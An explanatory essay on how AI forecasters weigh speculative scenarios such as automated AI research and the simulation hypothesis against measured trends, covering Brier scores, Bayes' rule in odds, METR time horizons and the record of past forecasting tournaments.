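# How forecasters should weigh speculative long-tail scenarios against observable near-term AI trends

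## What a forecaster has to decide

AI forecasting means assigning probabilities to what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by what date, and with what effects. Much of it is trend-based, extending measurements such as computing power or scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) into the future. Forecasters also argue about speculative scenarios, which rest mainly on reasoning, with little or no direct measurement. One is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round goes faster than the last. Another is the simulation hypothesis, in which some other civilization is running our world on a computer. Forecasters disagree about how much weight such scenarios deserve, but they have to decide, because nobody has time to study everything.

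Suppose a forecaster has ten free hours and three questions that she could spend them on.

One question is about a benchmark score at the end of 2027. She could model it on a question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the longest "time horizon" any AI would reach by the end of that year. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, in this case 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median answer was 3.4 hours among AI experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A 2027 version would also have a published series to extend and a set date for checking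 the answer.

Another question is whether AI will take over AI research. There is something to measure here, though less. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, includes one forecaster's estimate that AI assistance currently doubles the speed of coding, with a rough lower bound of 1.04 times. But faster coding is a long way from research that needs no human researchers. A forecaster using this estimate would have to explain why one would lead to the other, and decide what counts as "taking over".

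The last question is whether we live in a simulation, and forecasters have no data series to extend for it. The best-known case for taking the possibility seriously is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* makes clear that this argument relies on premises about future technology.

A forecaster first needs to know what her time could change, whether that is a probability or somebody's plans. She can then decide whether to start with the question that has the best data or the one with the highest stakes.

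### Probabilities and where they start

A forecast is a probability for a claim about the future that is precise enough for people to agree later whether it came true. (A forecaster can also spread probability over a range of dates or scores.) Credence is a broader term for the probability a person gives to any claim. Someone can have a 10% credence in the simulation hypothesis without having made a forecast, because the hypothesis may never be checked.

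Groups of forecasters usually report a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean, or ordinary average, can be much higher than the median when a few people give high answers. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by the users clearthis and Caracoa on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether this would happen before July 2025. (The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics.) Across 73 forecasters, the median was 1.0% and the mean 2.8%. One high answer in a group of ten can produce a similar gap. If nine people say 1% and one says 20%, the median is 1% and the mean is 2.9%.

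A forecaster has to decide where a probability should start. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to address this question with a story about a textbook, which he retold in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). About fifty years before the interview, he and several colleagues were writing a high-school course on judgement and decision making. He asked everyone to write down, independently, when they would hand the finished book to the ministry of education. Every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven or eight years. He rated their own team slightly below average.

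The expert already knew all of this when he wrote his optimistic estimate on the slip of paper. That estimate took the inside view, reasoning from the details of the case in front of him. His second answer took the outside view, predicting from how similar past cases had turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces the outside view to a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Lovallo. The similar past cases are the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is its base rate, which was 40% for never finishing.

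Good forecasters tend to start with the outside view and then use the inside view to adjust the estimate. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting* gives the example of a war between the two Koreas in the next ten years. About fifty years have passed since they last fought, so the outside view puts the chance per decade at not much above 20%. North Korea now has fewer allies than it once had, which makes it less likely to start a war, so the inside view lowers the estimate to perhaps 15%.

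This works well when the reference class is obvious, as it was for the textbook, but often it isn't. For such cases, Kahneman advised trying more than one class and thinking harder if the resulting forecasts differ, as they do for AI. A trend-based forecast is in effect an outside view whose reference class is the recent history of the same series, which has grown fast. A forecaster who instead asks how often a new technology has taken over a whole profession within a few years will start from a much lower number. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* warns that when each side of a dispute argues from its own outside view, the discussion ends without agreement.

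### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract that from the forecast, and square the difference. A forecast of 5% therefore scores:

- if the event happens: (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025
- if it does not: (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

Lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is her average across many questions, and someone who always answers 50% gets exactly 0.25. Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. If a forecaster's real credence is *p* and she reports *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Shading the number up to sound alarmed, or down to sound sober, worsens her expected score.

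With rare events, however, the Brier score barely penalises a forecaster for calling them impossible. Suppose the right answer to each of twenty questions is 5%, and one of the twenty events happens. A forecaster who said 5% each time averages 0.0475, while one who said 0% each time averages a slightly worse 0.05. Luck on a single ordinary question could outweigh that difference. So although Brier scores are a good test of judgement about events of middling probability, they are a poor test of whether somebody has thought carefully about the tail, the part of a distribution far from its centre.

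### Three things people call "long-tail"

The phrase "long-tail scenario" covers unlikely outcomes, extreme outcomes, and hypotheses that we don't expect any observation to test. A scenario can be more than one of these, but none implies another, and each calls for different treatment.

Forecasters routinely deal with unlikely outcomes. The question closes, everyone gets a score, and a track record builds up. In summer 2026, for example, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to an earlier forecast of 7% by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its AI had found. One such surprise is weak evidence of a bad forecast, since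 events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But an outcome can also look unlikely because the forecaster has centred her distribution in the wrong place. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 the top score was 94%.

Extreme outcomes are a matter of size, and they need not be improbable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The same panel also considered something far worse, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put the chance of that by 2030 at 1%. A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people. So on that figure, and counting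 only this one kind of disaster, the median number of deaths is zero while the mean is at least 8 million. A forecaster who reports only the median has left out the whole problem. (Distributions in which a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average are called fat-tailed.)

The simulation hypothesis belongs alone under the remaining heading because nobody expects to see evidence for it, whether or not it is true. "It's arguably not testable," the astronomer David Kipping says in Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, and the mathematician Houman Owhadi adds that a simulation with infinite computing power could hide itself from us completely. Evidence is conceivable, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that he would have to change his mind if a Windows error screen appeared across the sky, though he doesn't expect that to happen. In *On whether we're living in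 a simulation*, he asks believers to name the evidence that bears on the question.

A scenario can be speculative without being improbable. A Scientific American headline puts the chances that we live in a simulation at about 50–50. On Metaculus, 146 people settled on 16% for *Are we in a simulated reality?*, and the site later resolved the question as No. That gives the crowd an excellent Brier score of 0.0256, but we still don't know whether we live in a simulation, because a question that closes on a date can test only what its rules count as an answer.

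AI taking over AI research shows how misleading the single label can be. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", which is hardly remote. The consequences could be extreme, and new evidence for or against it appears every month. It is a mistake to group it with the simulation hypothesis just because both sound like science fiction.

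### Changing a probability and changing a priority

A speculative scenario can change the probability a forecaster gives to a near-term event. It can also change what is worth studying or what other people should prepare for. People arguing about speculation tend to confuse these effects. They raise a probability because the scenario could be enormously important, or ignore the subject because it won't affect next year's scores.

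A small example with invented figures shows how far apart the answers can be. Let the near-term event be that AI passes some threshold on a benchmark by the end of 2027, and let the scenario be that AI takes over AI research during that year. Our forecaster gives the scenario 10%. She thinks the threshold will fall with probability 90% if the scenario comes true and 80% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

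0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.81

Without the scenario she would have answered 80%. Hours of thought about automated research have changed her forecast by one percentage point, which is less than she could gain by checking the benchmark for errors. Suppose a government office could spend $1 million on a plan that would save $50 million if the scenario came true and nothing otherwise. If the scenario has a 10% chance, the plan would save $5 million on average, so the office should pay for it even though the scenario barely changes the benchmark forecast.

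Conversely, a large change in a forecast can have little practical effect. News that a company has moved a release from December to January might cut the same forecast from 80% to 40%, but nobody outside the forecasting tournament would need to act on it.

Zvi thinks fully automated AI research in 2027 is less likely than not, but he still considers it a bad plan to assume there will be more time. He is equally critical of plans that fail if 2027 passes without it. Neither judgement requires the probability to be above one half.

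Sometimes a scenario changes both the probability and the priority. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of the AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Suppose our forecaster adopts both figures, treats slow and rapid as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Her overall probability is then 0.264%, more than three times the 0.08% she would give if she ignored the rapid case, and about three quarters of it comes from that case.

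### Odds, and evidence that changes nothing

To tell whether an observation should change a credence, forecasters use Bayes' rule. It is easiest to handle in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives from the definition of conditional probability, is then a single multiplication:

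new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

The *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a drug test. In some population, 3% of people use heroin. The test comes back positive for 95% of users and 10% of non-users, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. Joe, picked at random, tests positive. His odds of being a user rise from 3 to 97 to 28.5 to 97, a probability of 22.7%. Despite the strong evidence, he is still probably not a user, because his initial odds were so low. Similarly, one striking piece of news can multiply the odds of a remote scenario several times over and still leave it improbable.

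The same rule applies to the forecaster's own questions (the numbers are again invented). She gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal. She then learns that in May an AI reached a time horizon that most forecasters had not expected until December. She judges this 60% likely if the hypothesis is true and 30% likely if it is false. The ratio is 2, so her odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, and her credence rises to 33%.

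The same steps apply to the simulation hypothesis. Before the early result came in, her 20% credence in the speed-up made that result 36% likely overall (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30). Unless she can find some reason why simulated AI should improve faster than unsimulated AI, that figure is the same whether or not we live in a simulation. The ratio is therefore 1, so the result leaves her odds on the simulation hypothesis unchanged.

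The simulation hypothesis and the benchmark forecast are irrelevant to each other, so a forecaster can predict the benchmark result without deciding whether we live in a simulation. If the benchmark threshold has an 80% chance of being passed whether or not we do, then averaging over the two cases gives 80% at any credence in the hypothesis. With the Metaculus crowd's 16%, the calculation is 0.16 × 0.80 + 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.80. With 50%, the result is also 0.80.

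Someone could dispute the likelihood ratio of 1, but they would have to name a near-term event that is more probable in a simulated world than in an unsimulated one and explain why. They could also accept the ratio and still argue that people in a simulation ought to live differently. A likelihood ratio can't settle that argument because it is about priorities.

Few good forecasters do this arithmetic. Tim Minto, one of Tetlock's best, made hundreds of updates without once using Bayes' theorem, though he had a feel for how much a given piece of news should change his forecast. Writing out the rule is mostly useful for checking arguments, because whoever brings up a scenario then has to say which observations it makes more likely, and by how much. The forecaster also needs old odds to multiply, and for the benchmark question can get them from the measured trend.

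## Starting from the measured trend

The benchmark question is the easiest of the forecaster's three, because other people have already done the measuring. She can extend their series in six steps:

1. Choose a series that matches the question, ideally the one that will settle it.
2. Choose a scale on which past progress looks like a straight line.
3. Fit a growth rate.
4. Extend the line to the date in the question.
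5. Add an error band.
6. Write down what would break the trend.

The arithmetic is short. Most of the trouble comes from choosing the series and deciding how far back to start it.

A single benchmark is usually a poor basis for a long-term trend. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, explains that AIs soon learn to ace each test, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. The forecaster also has to decide which models to count. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone can look like steady progress with one jump, but adding the models that Anthropic keeps for internal use reveals a speed-up. If only public models can settle the forecaster's question, she should fit her trend to those.

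### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids the problem of short-lived tests by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs. Its set of 228 tasks includes 31 that should take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. METR estimates the time for tasks without reliable timings, and it had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks. Each AI attempts every task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that falls from near-certain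 success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

In terms of odds, the curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which requires a shorter task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, so a time horizon quoted without its success rate is ambiguous by about a factor of ten. The same ratio puts *b* at about 0.58, which means each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about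 1.5.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AIs are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI can also succeed consistently at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently at others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

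Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led METR's chart of May 2026. METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the model during the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, although Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts it at 4 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. METR therefore released harder tasks in November, which are presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended.

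### A cross-check from Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam reports that among the models METR measured, a gain of about five points on this index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two growth rates. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double every 4.3 months on Epoch's figure and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's. (Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its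 own development?*)

These rates are close to METR's recent trend, but they only weakly confirm it, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own sample. The index is more useful for task lengths beyond the range of METR's tasks. Todd used Anthropic's version to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which METR's spring tasks could not have measured reliably.

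### Extending the line

Suppose the forecaster starts from an 80% horizon of 3 hours in April 2026. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, after *m* months it will be 3 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours. This is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a doubling.

| Doubling time | December 2026 (8 months) | December 2027 (20 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.6 hours | 22 hours |
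| 4 months | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| 3 months | 19 hours | 305 hours |

The 4-month and 7-month trends differ by less than a factor of two at the end of 2026 and by more than a factor of four a year later. A forecaster hardly needs to choose between them for a question about next month.

She could also choose a different curve. METR tried a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either. An S-curve that eventually levels off is plausible for almost any technology, but METR has seen no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling. Without a slowdown, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

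### The recent trend or the long one

All three rows of the table have some basis in METR's data. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, which it rounds to 7 months. Starting in 2023 gives 131 days, and starting in 2024 gives 89.

The obvious argument for using the recent trend is that it reflects how companies build AI now. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how a METR researcher relied on the slower trend, which implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the researcher already felt that forecasts made on that basis were "much too conservative."

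*METR Time Horizons* links the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. While companies spend only a small share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, they can increase that spending much faster than their total computing power grows. They can't keep doing so once the share is sizeable, so the essay predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

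The measurements are also noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a 50% horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. Those estimates imply two doublings in six months, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be about eight months at the low end of that interval and about six weeks at the high end. David Rein of METR has stressed that the noise in this measurement is extreme.

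The time-horizon scale may also have overstated some of the progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models covered most of this easier range between March 2023 and December 2024, as the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1.

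However, growth has stayed fast beyond the easy stretch. Time horizons rose 18-fold in 14 months, from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is a doubling every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon is only 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time is under five months. So forecasters have good reason to put more weight on the recent trend for the next few months, and to shift some weight to the longer trend for later dates.

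She can combine the two trends instead of picking one. Suppose the question is whether the 80% horizon will exceed 40 hours in December 2027, and she thinks a typical error is a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale). Under the 4-month trend, which has a central estimate of 96 hours, the probability is about 90%. Under the 7-month trend, it is about 19%. If she weights them equally, her forecast is about 55%, and if she puts 70% of the weight on the faster trend, it is about 69%.

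### How wide to make the error band

A good error band separates uncertainty about the current level from uncertainty about growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

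If METR's human times were all double what they should be, every horizon would also be double what it should be, including next year's, but the growth rate would be the same. This error would have little effect on a forecast of METR's next published number. It would matter much more to someone who wants to know how long a job an AI can do in an office.

The human times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than a professional would about her own work. But METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

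Over long periods, the growth rate is the larger source of uncertainty. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Starting again from 3 hours in April 2026, this gives roughly 40 to 155 hours by December 2027. METR calculated that interval for the 50% horizon, but it finds very similar trends at 80%. The resulting range accounts only for errors in measuring past growth, not for the possibility that growth will change, so the forecaster should use a wider range.

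METR can also change the tasks it tests models on. When it moved from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. A forecaster whose question will be resolved using METR's figures needs to know which set of tasks will count, and should list a change of tasks among the things that could make her forecast wrong.

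### Why scores near 0% mislead

Steady progress can be invisible for a long time on a benchmark with no easy tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

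Going from 1% to 70.3% multiplies the odds of success by about 234, which is nearly eight doublings in eight months. Had the odds grown at a constant rate, the score would have been about 4% after two months, 13% after four and 38% after six. Someone watching the percentages would have seen a gain of three points in the first two months and 32 in the last two, and might have concluded that there had been a breakthrough in the autumn, even though the odds were growing at the same rate throughout.

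But a score of zero is no sign that a leap is coming, either. A model that narrowly misses every task gets the same zero as one that makes no progress on any of them. The forecaster can look for partial-credit scores or results on an easier version of the test. If neither is available, she should use the trend from a broader series, such as Epoch's index, and give a wide range of dates for when scores will start to climb.

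### Trends with no finish line

The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, has two objections to extending trends like these. People often extend them to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Ord's first objection is that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, we don't know what time horizon would amount to AGI. AIs keep mastering new benchmarks, but they may still be one layer of ability away from AGI, or ten.

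He has a good precedent in mathematics. By his account, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation until the twentieth century. Calculators then took over all of it, and mathematicians moved on to other work.

A forecaster can reply that uncertainty about the required horizon needn't make the date hopelessly vague. If she is unsure of it by a factor of 100, that is 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years on the 4-month trend and just under four on the 7-month one. This is a fair reply if AIs lack the ability to do longer tasks, but not if they lack something that longer tasks don't measure, such as Ord's candidates of choosing which questions are worth asking and inventing new concepts. The forecaster can ignore this dispute for her benchmark question, because that question already specifies the threshold.

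Ord's other objection applies even to her. Trends in AI depend on inputs, and some of these can't keep growing at the same rate. Companies expanded their computing power partly by spending more and taking over existing chips, but eventually they have to wait for new factories. Human writing is limited too, and each year's new books and papers add little to what companies already have.

METR says it has seen no slowdown so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic's internal data also found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review. Ord's point about inputs should therefore make little difference to a forecast for next spring. For the end of 2027 and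 beyond, it is a good reason to keep giving some weight to the 7-month trend, and some to even slower growth.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's criticism, published in November 2026, is about what we can infer about ordinary work from a time horizon. He used internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their employees had given to AI. He found that the AIs could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at an 80% success rate. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

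METR had warned that there would be a gap. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, which often involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. It also compares its testers to new hires, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. Naam notes that METR estimated the effect of this background at up to a factor of ten. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three or four times, which messier tasks may explain.

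Witkin takes the criticism further in *Against the METR graph*, concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, the tasks have loose limits on resources and don't involve coordinating or competing with anyone.

If the gap stays constant, real work follows the same trend as the benchmark, only later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if horizons double every 4 months, or about three years if they double every 7. METR found this sort of pattern in follow-up work on other subjects, with different horizons but similar exponential growth. Naam replies that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's extended trend.

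OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its coding agents perform for its own researchers. iXBT reports that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in the autumn on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in autumn than they had on the shorter ones in March. At success rates of around a quarter to a third, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in about seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long trend, although OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over.

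So AI seems to be improving quickly at long real tasks but still too unreliable to meet an 80% standard. Other tests of real work are consistent with this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task in a year.

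Naam's data should barely change a forecast of METR's next result, since that result will come from METR's tasks. But a forecaster predicting what AI will do inside a company should start from the company's own success rates, and use METR's benchmark only as one guide to how fast those rates might rise.

### When there is no series

Some questions have no measured trend to extend, perhaps because the event has never happened and nobody agrees how to measure progress towards it. The researcher Tom Davidson proposed a method for such cases in 2021, when forecasters had far fewer measurements of AI than they do now. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method.

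Davidson started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, the rule puts the chance of success next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Counting each year since 1956, when AI became a research field, as one failed attempt at AGI gives 65 failures by 2021 and a chance of 1 in 67 for the following year. But applied in 1956, the same rule would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten.

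Davidson therefore replaced the starting 50% with a lower figure taken from reference classes such as ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. If the starting chance is 1 in *m*, it falls to 1 in (*m* + *n*) after *n* failures. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, 65 failures reduce it to 1 in 365. Adding up the chances for the next 15 years gives a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. A forecaster who is surer of her starting figure can make it fall more slowly.

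The answer depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted each calendar year as an attempt, 8% when he counted each 1% increase in the total research done, and 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. He weighted these approaches equally and, after some further refinements, arrived at 8% overall.

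Forecasters shouldn't use that 8% today, because the method ignores evidence about how close AI is to the goal, and they now have plenty of it. Davidson acknowledged this weakness. The method is still a sensible starting point for an event that people have been trying to bring about without success. But it requires attempts that can be counted, so it can't supply a starting probability for the simulation hypothesis.

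## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

The forecaster can extend the trend to get a number for her benchmark question. Before relying on it, she can check how accurate earlier AI forecasts were and whether people who extended trends did better than those who used other methods.

Most forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021. He had professional superforecasters predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Both scores rose much faster than the superforecasters expected. Steinhardt held a follow-up contest for 2023, and the forecasts were too low again. Experts in the field underestimated progress by even more than the superforecasters did.

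### The 2022 tournament

A much larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They spent four months on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the tournament's four stages to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

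By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
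| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups. Superforecasters, who had the best records in past tournaments, had given them an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

Experts may have forecast AI better because they expect technology in general to move fast, rather than because they understand AI better. On climate technology, both experts and superforecasters were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament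 were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but they showed no advantage over extending the trend.

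### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started LEAP, a monthly survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It surveys 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The benchmark and catastrophe forecasts that opened this discussion came from LEAP.

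The panel's short-term benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low as well. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader's comment on that post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each and three between them. The forecast was still off by five years, but GPT-5.2 solved only two more problems than the earlier models had together.

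The time-horizon forecasts from spring 2026 are better evidence because anyone could compare them with a published trend. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 8 hours would take about 2.4 doublings. Even on METR's slower trend of one doubling every 7 months, that would take 17 months, until September 2027. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected an 8-hour horizon in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Before the survey closed, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that already covered about one of those doublings. An expert who forecast 2030 would have needed a reason to expect the trend to slow sharply and soon.

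LEAP panellists have changed their minds about AI's likely impact by 2040. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. On this scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity.

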